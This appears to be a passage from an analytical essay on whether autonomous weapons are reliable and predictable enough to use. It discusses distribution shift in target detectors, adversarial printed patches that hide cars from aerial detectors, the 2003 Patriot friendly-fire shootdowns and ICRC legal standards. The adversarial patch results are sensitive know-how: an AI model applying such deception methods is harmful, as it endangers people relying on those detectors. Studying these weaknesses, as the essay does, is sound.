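The calculation requires independent trials, and 300 pictures of the same tank from nearly the same angle are not independent. An earlier study by Baur and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Their detector for small surface landmines was 99.3% accurate on a test set they had only partially withheld from training, but 71.5% accurate on one they had withheld completely.

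Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure and record it properly. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026), for example, found that the labels for two types of mine had been swapped in one part of a public set of landmine photographs. Correcting the swap and grading the same predictions again raised the mean score of five detectors from 10.1% to 35.0%.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), some models scored lower because the box they drew around a military vehicle left out the gun barrel. According to the study, this probably does not matter in an operation, where the main thing is that the model found the vehicle. The study leaves open what counts as "reasonable performance", which it describes as heavily dependent on context.

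A perfect test record is evidence only about conditions like those tested. Model B fails 2% of the time, so it has about a 1 in 430 chance of passing 300 trials without a failure, and testers would almost certainly see it fail. Model A would pass all 300 trials if they tested it only in clear weather, and running 300,000 would not change that. The bound they calculated on its failure rate would be correct for clear weather but would not apply on a foggy coast.

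### When the conditions change

"Distribution shift" is the engineering term for a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. Kuntz uses the related term "drift" for differences that emerge over time. He imagines an algorithm that learns to find Russian forces from pictures of winter exercises, in which the vehicles are easy to see among bare trees. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are well camouflaged. The algorithm's accuracy may fall so far that it becomes useless for targeting, even though it has not broken down in any ordinary sense.

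Kuntz distinguishes accuracy, which soldiers need to confirm for a particular battle on a particular day, from robustness, which is a prediction about uses not yet fully specified. In 2025, Kuntz saw no sign that the US Department of Defense was developing a systematic set of tools for predicting either. Kuntz expects algorithms that combine several kinds of sensor reading, such as heat, shape and metal content, to be more robust, but concedes that nobody has demonstrated this systematically.

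Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested neural networks on images from synthetic aperture radar, which can picture the ground at night and through cloud. On a standard set of ten military vehicles, a modern network identified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, where the vehicle was, and trained and tested the network again on the thin frame of ground that remained. It still identified 73.3% of the vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around the vehicles therefore contained much of the information needed for a high score, and that ground will look different in a war.

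Shaya used a newer set of images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle, to measure how a change of scene affects a network's score. A network trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes and 22.8% on three more cluttered ones. When Shaya showed the network only the vehicle, in both training and testing, its score on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading it there. A second network, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied even more on the background, but its scores on the standard tests were almost identical to the first network's. A buyer who compared only those scores could not have known that the second network relied more on the background.

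Accuracy also depended heavily on the viewing angle. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the angles at which the radar was pointed down at the vehicles. Accuracy averaged about 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

These failures resemble A's fog, because the operators know the angle in advance. Shaya suggests computing the gap for every candidate vehicle and passing the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. An operator who does not know which angles the training data covered is in the position of C's crew, and the network's output may not help. In one experiment, the training data included images at the test angle for 30 types of vehicle but had a gap of 45 degrees for ten others. The network correctly identified only 9% of the images of those ten types and mislabelled 89.5% as one of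 the 30. It correctly identified about 69% of the images of the 30 types, so a user who mostly encountered those might well think it competent at that angle.

Lekhak and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a system can score well on a test without being technically predictable. They trained 35 detectors on photographs of imitation landmines in Italy and tested them on new photographs from Italy and the United States. The American photographs also differed in slope, viewpoint, distance and how much vegetation or other objects hid the mines. Each detector was scored from 0 to 1, based on the share of mines it found and the share of its detections that were correct.

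All 35 detectors scored lower in the United States than in Italy, but by very different amounts. YOLO26-Nano, a small, fast detector, and RF-DETR-Large were practically tied in Italy, at 0.874 and 0.880. In the United States, RF-DETR-Large fell only to 0.799, while YOLO26-Nano fell to 0.235 and the share of mines it found fell from 79% to 19%. YOLOv12-Small, which had the best Italian score, lost almost half of it. Larger versions of the same detector did not consistently lose less than smaller ones.

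More training does not always help. In the *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology*, additional training on civilian drone pictures modestly improved recognition of military targets from the air but worsened recognition from the ground. Developers who measured only recognition from the air would have counted the change as an improvement.

A tool that warned users when conditions had shifted would make C more like A. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three open-source tools of this kind on the sort of imagery that drones collect. The tools differed in how they detected shifts and how long they took. Speed matters on a small aircraft with little computing power because users need the warning before the strike.

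Kuntz also suggests that units in fast-changing battles might collect fresh data and retrain their algorithms in the field. This could restore accuracy, but the retrained algorithm would be a new one, so the old one's 300 trials without a failure would no longer be much evidence of how the new one performs. Kuntz does not discuss this problem.

### When an enemy changes them

An enemy, unlike fog, can design the conditions in which a weapon fails.

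Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured how well printed patterns can hide cars from a detector that views them from above. They assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector, and used a computer to adjust a pattern step by step until the detector was as unsure as possible that a vehicle was there. Pasting this pattern onto the car roofs in digital images lowered the detector's score from 56.2% to 6.0%. A random pattern of the same kind lowered it to 20.0%, so covering part of the roof explains some of the drop, but the designed pattern lowered the score considerably more. Simulated bad weather without any pattern lowered the score to 34.2%.

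Woo and Lee then printed the patterns, put them on and around real cars, and filmed the cars from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. The results varied much more than in the digital tests. In the street, with the pattern on the roof, the detector kept between 20% and 34% of its normal confidence that a vehicle was present. In the car park, it kept between 21% and 75%. Strips laid on the ground around the car had reduced the detector's confidence the most in the digital tests, but worked less well than the roof patterns in the street. The study used an older detector and three civilian cars, and assumed an unusually well-informed attacker, so its percentages can't be used as estimates for a military system. But the results show that even a digital test of deception is a poor guide, for both attacker and defender, to how well the deception will work outdoors.

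Deception can also make a past failure rate a poor guide to future failures. The 2% rate in the opening example was due to the weather, and the crews could expect it to hold as long as they stayed where they were. If an enemy learns of A's weakness and makes smoke, the rate will depend on how much smoke the enemy can make. A's crew will at least see the smoke, but C's crew will not know that it matters, so the enemy will be able to predict C's failures better than its own crew can.

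An enemy can also exploit a long and steady record. Kuntz describes a missile that, in every test flight the other side watches, feints to the right before it strikes. The defenders train their interceptors on years of this data. Just before the war, the attackers reprogram the missile to feint to the left.

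## The view that proven reliability is enough

Armies have always had to act on test records, even though these can mislead. A gunner who fires an artillery shell usually can't explain the chemistry of its fuse, but relies on a firing table, compiled from test shots, that gives the range for each charge and angle. When a shell hits a school, people don't ask whether the gunner understood how it works. Nobody accepts ignorance of chemistry as an excuse if the gunner aimed at the school, and if a hidden defect sent the shell there, people blame the factory or call it an accident.

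One view of autonomous weapons holds that a person can responsibly use a weapon, however opaque, if tests have shown that it works often enough in the intended use. On this view, the user must still choose a lawful target type and a suitable place, as with any weapon, but does not need to understand the machine beyond knowing its record.

### Opaque things that people already trust

Commanders also rely on soldiers without being able to inspect how they make decisions. Wood (2024) points out in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that human combatants and combat assault dogs are opaque, yet can be highly reliable. Surprises are always possible with an opaque combatant or weapon, and a responsible commander plans for them, but they need not be common.

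Medicine offers a close parallel. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody is sure why it works. The evidence that patients improved was justification enough. Relying on plausible explanations has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from cancer patients because they thought this made a recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed that it did not. If an opaque program finds more tumours than a transparent one, a hospital that insists on the transparent one will miss tumours it could have found. On this argument, regulators should treat opaque programs like drugs and approve each one only for the tasks on which trials have tested it.

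The parallel with medicine is weaker for weapons that act autonomously. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor who reads a program's output can order another test before acting on it. An enemy would also study a weapon to learn how to fool it, which diseases don't do with medical scanners.

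### Reliable at what, and in whose hands

Wood argues that no single score can express how reliable a weapon is. Even how often a rifle jams depends on where it is used. It may hardly ever jam in a laboratory, but jam increasingly often in a forest, a swamp and a sandy desert. A sandstorm can change the rate within an hour. The rate also depends on the user, because a trained marine clears sand from the breech and a novice may not. Wood therefore wants testers to ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task when a particular user operates it. This argument weakens the case of both critics who dismiss autonomous weapons as a class for being unreliable and manufacturers who advertise a single accuracy figure.

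How reliable a weapon is depends on how its task is described, as Wood's example of the anti-radiation missile shows. This missile homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view, and generally can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If fired where both are present, it may well hit the civilian one. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the user's negligence. Although the missile is very reliable at homing in on transmitters, it may be very unreliable at destroying enemy radars in a town. Testing how well it homes in doesn't establish how well it picks out enemy radars, so proven reliability can only be enough if the tests covered everything the user needs the weapon to get right.

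Wood also holds that a system has to be predictable to count as reliable. This is right if it means only that the failure rate must hold steady under the same conditions, since otherwise past launches could not be used to estimate the chance that the next one will fail. But reliability does not require anyone to predict the outcome of each use. Model B, the imaginary weapon that fails at random, is 98% reliable even though no one can predict which launches will fail.

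### The comparison with human performance

The obvious benchmark for an autonomous weapon is how well people do the same job. If soldiers misidentify 3% of the targets they attack and a machine misidentifies 2%, a commander who rejects the machine because it is opaque accepts one more mistake in every hundred attacks, and a mistake is no less harmful to its victim when a human makes it.

Davidovic and Regan argue in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that testers should compare a weapon with the available alternatives, human or mechanical, in each environment where it might be used. Hypothetical error rates show why each environment needs its own comparison. In this example, nine-tenths of the attacks take place on open ground and the rest on crowded ground.

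| Share of attacks on the wrong target | Open ground | Crowded ground | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers everywhere | 3% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Machine everywhere | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Machine on open ground, soldiers on crowded ground | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |

The machine makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers overall, so a rule that allowed any weapon "better than humans" would allow it everywhere, even on crowded ground, where it makes twice as many mistakes as they do. The best policy is to use each where it makes fewer mistakes, but a commander can do that only if the testers have published separate figures for each type of ground.

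Wood thinks the fair comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones, not between a machine and a person. A robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist to keep it working. Their skill affects how well it performs in battle, and laboratory tests of the machine alone cannot measure that effect.

Two groups with the same error rate can also pose different risks. A hundred soldiers who each make mistakes 2% of the time will rarely all make one on the same day, but a hundred copies of one program might, if they meet conditions that the program can't handle. The two groups could have the same average record over a year, but a commander would have good reason to worry more about the second group's worst day.

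### What the tests would have to cover

Davidovic and Regan use just war theory to ask what a state owes to others while it prepares for war. They conclude that it may not field AI-enabled weapons without rigorous testing, and that a single round of tests before deployment is not enough. Developers often build these weapons with software from several suppliers, so that one algorithm's output becomes another's input. Good results in one climate also may not carry over to another.

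They therefore want testing to continue throughout a weapon's life, under rules that state beforehand which changes require which new tests. A new region or new training data might require repeating some tests, and a larger change might require repeating all of them. For a weapon that keeps learning in use, the rules must also set a limit on acceptable change.

Armed forces would introduce the weapon gradually. They might permit only a few functions at first and allow more as evidence accumulated, much as hospitals give junior doctors more independence over time. In "shadow testing", the software records what it would have done in a real situation but cannot act. Testers use such results to work out the operating envelope, the conditions in which they expect the weapon to perform as intended. Davidovic and Regan also want tests of the weapon together with its operators, including those with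 different kinds of training.

Even these advocates of testing want some understanding of a system as well as a record of its reliability. They argue that testers need to know something about why it goes wrong in order to find the limits of its operating envelope, and that operators need to know enough to judge how far to rely on it.

### Who produces the proof

A commander who relies on a weapon's proven reliability depends on the people who tested it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the United States certify autonomous weapons before awarding contracts for them, so that the military and Congress would know where each system can be trusted and where it is most likely to fail. But since 2025, the US government has been cutting back independent oversight of weapons testing.

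Operational testing examines whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. The US Department of Defense has a small Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation that oversees this testing for major weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* points out that he also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth justified the changes by citing a review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment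 of weapons.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the effects a year later. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO notes that the testing office reduced the number of programmes it oversees in 2025, and asks whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee fast-track and classified programmes. GAO also found that, because of the staff cuts, weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness and survivability, as reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). By August 2026 the testing office had also removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Two members of Congress protested that these reports are an important source of information about whether weapons are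 safe and effective.

None of this evidence concerns a particular autonomous weapon, and a weapon may work well even if nobody has documented that it does. But the view requires proof of reliability, and there are now fewer independent staff to check that proof and fewer public documents that might contain it.

### Reliability as a reason to refuse

The same standard can count against autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, also known as the Department of War, which wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough"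 to power fully autonomous weapons. The department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law (DW, 2026).

Amodei gave different grounds for the two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. Much of the objection to the weapons would therefore no longer apply if someone proved them reliable enough. Some of it might remain, because Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained troops.

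The statement doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or a test to establish one. It also concerns frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, so it has little bearing on the rule-based software that controls a ship's defensive gun.

### The Patriot's record in 2003

The Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, is a hard case for this view because it performed both very well and very badly in the same war. When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriots were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably successfully. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. During the same campaign, Patriots shot down a British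 Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Patriot's reliability in these figures depends on what is counted. It stopped eight or nine of nine missiles, but two of the 11 engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that 18% rate as unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even this low error rate made nearly a fifth of the engagements wrong. The imaginary classifier had the same problem in a place where few objects were military.

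### How the Patriots came to fire on friendly aircraft

A Patriot battery detected the Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery then sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the airmen did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it.

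The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry estimated that they had about a minute to decide, but Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

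The Army already had evidence of these weaknesses. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led an Army review of the incidents, found that several operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles, but that this information had not been included in crew training. The Defense Science Board noted that the main IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

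The F/A-18 was shot down in a different way, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a launcher fires as soon as it is ready, and one launcher fired. Its interceptor, searching for the nonexistent missile, hit the F/A-18 instead. In earlier accounts, Hawley and the Defense Science Board described the aircraft itself as misclassified.

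### What the investigators concluded

The British inquiry found several contributing causes: the faulty IFF, the missing code, the broad classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and isolation, and the planning of aircraft routes. It thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Defense Science Board blamed poor identification of friend or foe (IFF), poor information sharing between air defence systems, and a way of operating the Patriot that was "a poor match" to the war. A largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks, but this war involved few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also counted a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy system, so automation was not the only source of mistaken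 identity.

Hawley traced the problem to the Patriot's design. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was far less risk of confusing a target with something else. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, it advised against using that mode. Success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army trust the mode too much, and Hawley's warnings in 1992 had no effect. Hawley still thinks that armies need such automation against mass missile attacks, but that only expert crews who have learned when to doubt it should use it. Ding (2024) puts more weight on software development, and attributes the malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and its contractors.

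### Which property was missing

In the Tornado case, the classification software worked as designed, since the aircraft met its criteria for a missile. The aircraft's IFF was unreliable, but the Patriot did not malfunction. It was technically predictable in one respect, because it misclassified aircraft in war as it had in tests. But it lacked operational predictability for the crew, who could not anticipate that it would label a descending jet as a missile. They also did not understand its limits. Like the crew of Model C, they had a weapon with a weakness that nobody had told them about.

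The F/A-18 case began with a reliability failure, the false track, and became fatal because the officer who gave the order did not foresee what the launchers would do. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the rule about automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The rule was simple enough to fit on a card, so opaque software was not the problem. Operational predictability was missing at that point, and a better record against missiles would not have supplied it.

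### The reply that the tests measured the wrong thing

Defenders of the view can reply that the Patriot's reliability was never proven for this use. Its success against missiles did not show how often a Patriot with an ordinary crew would leave friendly aircraft alone in a crowded sky, and the existing evidence on that was poor. Hawley's findings support this reply. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for known classification errors, but no one tested this assumption, and the hardware and crew together were not reliable enough at telling friend from foe.

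Defenders of this view could have made the reply before the war, based on the original guidance, the test results and Hawley's warnings. They would have advised the Army not to use the automatic mode as it did. The reply would be weak if they could make it only after a failure, since any failure shows that some condition differed from the tests.

But the right record would have been hard to obtain. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a Patriot shoots down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights, testers would need about 61,500 flights without a friendly shootdown, about 50% more than the coalition flew in the war. Simulations could supply some of those flights, but only to the extent that they resembled a real war. Better evidence also did not always lead to better decisions. When the Army later tested software meant to correct the faults, Hawley's team saw similar shootdowns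 "all-too-frequently" in the trials, yet the problems with crews and training were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

The reply also requires more of users than the original view did. A battery's record of stopping missiles is still accurate when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby, but someone has to notice that its job has changed. Wood accepts this, and asks for competent users who can recognise a system's limitations and respond to them. A gunner similarly has to know how far away the target is to use a firing table. The Patriot crews needed to know which aircraft were around them and how the system might misread them, but their commanders had sent them to war without either kind of knowledge.

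## The view that the effects of each attack must be predictable

A rival to the view that proven reliability is enough holds that nobody may activate an autonomous weapon unless they can foresee, well enough, what it will do in the place and during the time it will operate. The Patriot crews lacked this kind of knowledge. The ICRC and SIPRI have developed this view in the most detail.

### From legal duties to "reasonable certainty"

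The argument begins with the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, which apply to attacks. A commander has to comply with them in every attack, and a record of lawful attacks does not excuse an unlawful one.

These duties largely concern an attack's effects, and both the civilian harm and the military advantage depend on when and where the attack takes place. For example, destroying a radar may harm more civilians if it stands beside a clinic than if it stands on an empty hill. The strike may be valuable on the morning of an air raid but nearly pointless the day after.

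Boulanin and colleagues ask for "reasonable certainty" about an attack's effects, because attackers cannot limit or weigh effects they cannot foresee. The user needs to know enough about the place and the weapon to foresee how the two will interact. They add that the user must also be able to influence what the weapon does in that attack, even if its effects are perfectly foreseeable.

The ICRC compares using a weapon without such knowledge to "blind firing". A soldier who shoots through a closed door without knowing who is behind it acts wrongly even if the bullet happens to hit an enemy. Similarly, on the ICRC's account, a user who activates a weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger it launches an indiscriminate attack, whatever the weapon then hits.

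On this view, a user needs to know more than a weapon's failure rate. Model B, the imaginary weapon that fails at random in 2% of launches, could meet the standard over empty sea, where a stray attack would hit no civilians or civilian property. A weapon that never malfunctions could still fail to meet it in a town if its target profile also matches delivery vans.

Much of the knowledge required is practical. The ICRC gives the example of a guided bomb, which is not an autonomous weapon. A commander has to know whether the bomb steers by satellite signals or by laser, because an enemy can fake the signals or block the laser with smoke. The user of an autonomous weapon also has to know how darkness, bad weather and decoys affect its sensors.

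### How certain is "reasonably" certain?

The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful is most sensibly read as requiring users to consider each kind of strike that might realistically occur, and not just the average result. Taken literally, the demand would rule out every autonomous weapon, since any of them might malfunction. But the ICRC also says that users need to account for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable", and that they must be able to predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". On this reading, a one-in-a-million risk of malfunction need not prevent a launch, but a foreseeable strike on a school bus cannot be offset by fifty good strikes on tanks.

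How far users may consider strikes together depends on what counts as one attack. Several states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold that attackers should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for loitering weapons that target radars in a single assault on an air defence system, because each strike contributes to the larger result. If the strikes are unrelated, the user must justify each one by its own advantage.

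The standard is easiest to meet for "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their status rarely changes between activation and strike. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only these objects. People are the hardest targets to judge in advance, because a soldier can gain protection within seconds by surrendering or falling unconscious. States also disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk.

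Neither the ICRC nor Boulanin and colleagues say how likely an unlawful strike can be before a commander no longer counts as reasonably certain. Two careful commanders could therefore disagree about whether to launch the same weapon in the same circumstances.

### The proposed ban

The ICRC (2021) called on states to turn this reasoning into binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. It restated the proposal in a later position paper, which it reissued in December 2025. The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General had jointly urged states to finish negotiating such rules by 2026.

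The ban on unpredictable weapons would be total for any weapon whose design prevents users from foreseeing its effects. If users can foresee a weapon's effects in some circumstances but not in others, the ban would cover only the unpredictable uses. The ICRC bases the total ban partly on an existing rule against weapons that are "indiscriminate by nature", meaning that users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires.

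It is less clear which weapons are unpredictable by design. The ICRC names certain swarms and weapons that use machine learning as likely examples. The members of a complex swarm may interact in ways that nobody programmed, so a commander can predict the swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a weapon.

Uncertainty that can be expressed in probabilities is not enough to make a weapon unlawful. Artillery is lawful even though a gunner can't predict exactly where a shell will land. The objection to swarms must be that their possible effects are too varied or too poorly known, and critics would have to show this for each type of swarm. The same applies to neural networks that have stopped learning, whose effects a user may be able to predict quite well after thorough tests in the relevant conditions.

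The ICRC's wording also goes further than its legal argument supports. The argument establishes that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects. Understanding the weapon helps users predict them, and explanations help investigators afterwards, but the ICRC would need a further argument to show that a user who can already predict the effects needs that understanding or those explanations.

### Three kinds of control

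Users can make a weapon's effects more predictable without changing its software. Boulanin and colleagues studied how armed forces already do this and described three kinds of control.

Controls on the parameters of use limit what the weapon can do. A user can narrow the target profile, put schools and hospitals on a no-strike list, shrink the area, shorten the mission or load fewer munitions. A fail-safe can make the weapon switch off, return or destroy itself if it leaves its area or runs out of time. In 1907, states similarly agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them.

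Controls on the environment limit what the weapon can encounter. Air defence units warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay out of an area while an autonomous mode is on. On land, armies can put up barriers and signs. These measures work only if people notice and obey them. Fences and warning signs did not do enough to protect civilians from landmines. In a city, it may be impossible to keep civilians away.

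Controls through human-machine interaction allow a person to watch the weapon and stop it. Supervision lets the user act on information that arrives after launch, such as a bus pulling up beside the target, even though it does not improve the original forecast. Boulanin and colleagues therefore say that controls can "reduce or compensate" for unpredictability.

A supervisor needs a clear view of the target and its surroundings, a fast communication link and enough time to think. People pay less attention during long, quiet watches and when they believe a system is reliable. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed is the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads plus one safety officer. Four drones with one payload each would need nine people. An army that bought the drones to save on personnel might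 be reluctant to assign that many.

One kind of control can sometimes make up for the weakness of another. If an enemy might jam the radio link, the user can choose a smaller area or a narrower target profile. When missiles approach a ship too fast for a supervisor to judge each one, the crew depends more on keeping civilian aircraft away. But Boulanin and colleagues think users will need all three kinds in most foreseeable situations.

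### How area and time change the risk

Suppose a weapon searches for tanks in a place where, on average, 0.5 civilian vehicles appear per square kilometre per hour. It wrongly attacks 2% of them. If the vehicles appear independently, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − *e*^(−*rATq*),

where *r* is the rate at which civilian vehicles appear, *A* the area, *T* the time and *q* the share of them that the weapon wrongly attacks.

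The weapon encounters an average of 10 civilian vehicles when it operates over 10 square kilometres for 2 hours, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 18%. Limiting it to 1 square kilometre and half an hour reduces the average to 0.25 vehicles and the chance to about 0.5%. The table compares this reduction with other ways of lowering the risk.

| Mission | Average number of civilian vehicles | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
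|---|---|---|
| 10 km² for 2 hours | 10 | 18% |
| The same, with software that makes half as many errors | 10 | 9.5% |
| The same, with a supervisor who stops half of the wrongful attacks | 10 | 9.5% |
| The same, with road closures that keep out 90% of civilian vehicles | 1 | 2% |
| 1 km² for half an hour, with no other change | 0.25 | 0.5% |

To reduce the risk of the large mission to 0.5% through better software alone, developers would have to lower the error rate from 2% to 0.05%, a fortyfold improvement. The user achieves the same reduction by cutting the mission's area to a tenth and its duration to a quarter.

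However, if the tanks are spread evenly, the small mission will also find only a fortieth as many. A commander who orders forty small missions to make up for this again runs a risk of about 18%. Merely dividing a large mission into small ones does not reduce the number of wrongful attacks per tank destroyed.

The benefit comes from what crews can learn before each launch. They can check one square kilometre and the roads leading into it, and wait if refugees are passing through. A similar check of ten square kilometres would be out of date long before a two-hour mission ended. If checking let them avoid 90% of the civilian traffic, the risk over all forty missions would be about 2%.

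The effects of an attack can be predictable and still be unacceptable, as with the imaginary classifier when few objects were military. Over 100 square kilometres and 24 hours, the weapon would encounter about 1,200 civilian vehicles and wrongly attack about 24 of them. The standard therefore has to mean reasonable certainty that the effects will be lawful, not just reasonable certainty about what they will be.

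The formula is also too simple for many real places, because refugees often travel in convoys, and a weapon that mistakes one truck for a tank may well mistake the next one too. For the same average number of errors, such clustering makes a mission less likely to include any wrongful attack, but more likely to include several if it includes one.

### Unpredictability as recklessness

Another argument against unpredictable weapons is moral rather than legal. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022) examines three common objections to autonomous weapons, concerning dignity, human agency and responsibility gaps. Leveringhaus finds none decisive and concludes that unpredictability is a more serious problem.

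According to the dignity objection, it is degrading for a machine to choose who dies. Leveringhaus replies that deaths in war are often arbitrary anyway. A mortar crew does not choose which enemy soldiers its shell will kill, and NATO pilots bombing from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war never saw their targets.

Leveringhaus's own objection, based on human agency, is that a soldier can decide not to fire, perhaps out of pity, while an autonomous weapon will carry out its programming. Leveringhaus considers losing this ability to hold fire a real loss, but accepts that saving enough lives might outweigh it.

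Leveringhaus thinks the idea of a responsibility gap excuses the people who deploy the weapon too readily. They may be unable to predict exactly what it will do, but they know it is likely to do something unforeseen and choose to expose everyone in the area to that risk. States can also pay compensation for acts they did not order, as the United States did after a soldier left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians.

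On this view, a weapon's unpredictability is a reason to blame its user rather than an excuse. Leveringhaus argues that deploying an inherently unpredictable weapon is morally reckless in most cases, though perhaps not in extremely remote places. An autonomous submarine might misidentify a boat full of refugees as an enemy vessel. A robot that learns in the field might classify all children as threats after one child throws a rock. It may also be hard to regain control of such a weapon, for example if a war ends while the submarine is somewhere in the open ocean.

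Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that human soldiers are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus answers that human error would remain because the weapons cannot fully replace soldiers, and that the weapons are unlikely to perform better than people at present. He adds that a fully armed system can do far more damage than a single soldier. His claim about performance is the weakest, because it depends on the task and on the technology of 2022. His point about damage is stronger, and it supports the ICRC's proposal to limit how many strikes one weapon can carry out.

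Leveringhaus's conclusion also covers fewer weapons than it seems to. He distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones partly by their greater flexibility, which makes them less predictable. A ship's defensive gun that follows fixed rules is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition but might be only automated under his. If so, the charge of recklessness would not apply to it.

Blanchard and Taddeo make a related argument in *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). According to Wood's summary in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), they hold that autonomous weapons will be inherently unpredictable and so cannot count as discriminate. Their definition of an autonomous weapon is also narrow, because it requires a capacity for learning or some other ability that eventually makes the weapon unpredictable to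 its users.

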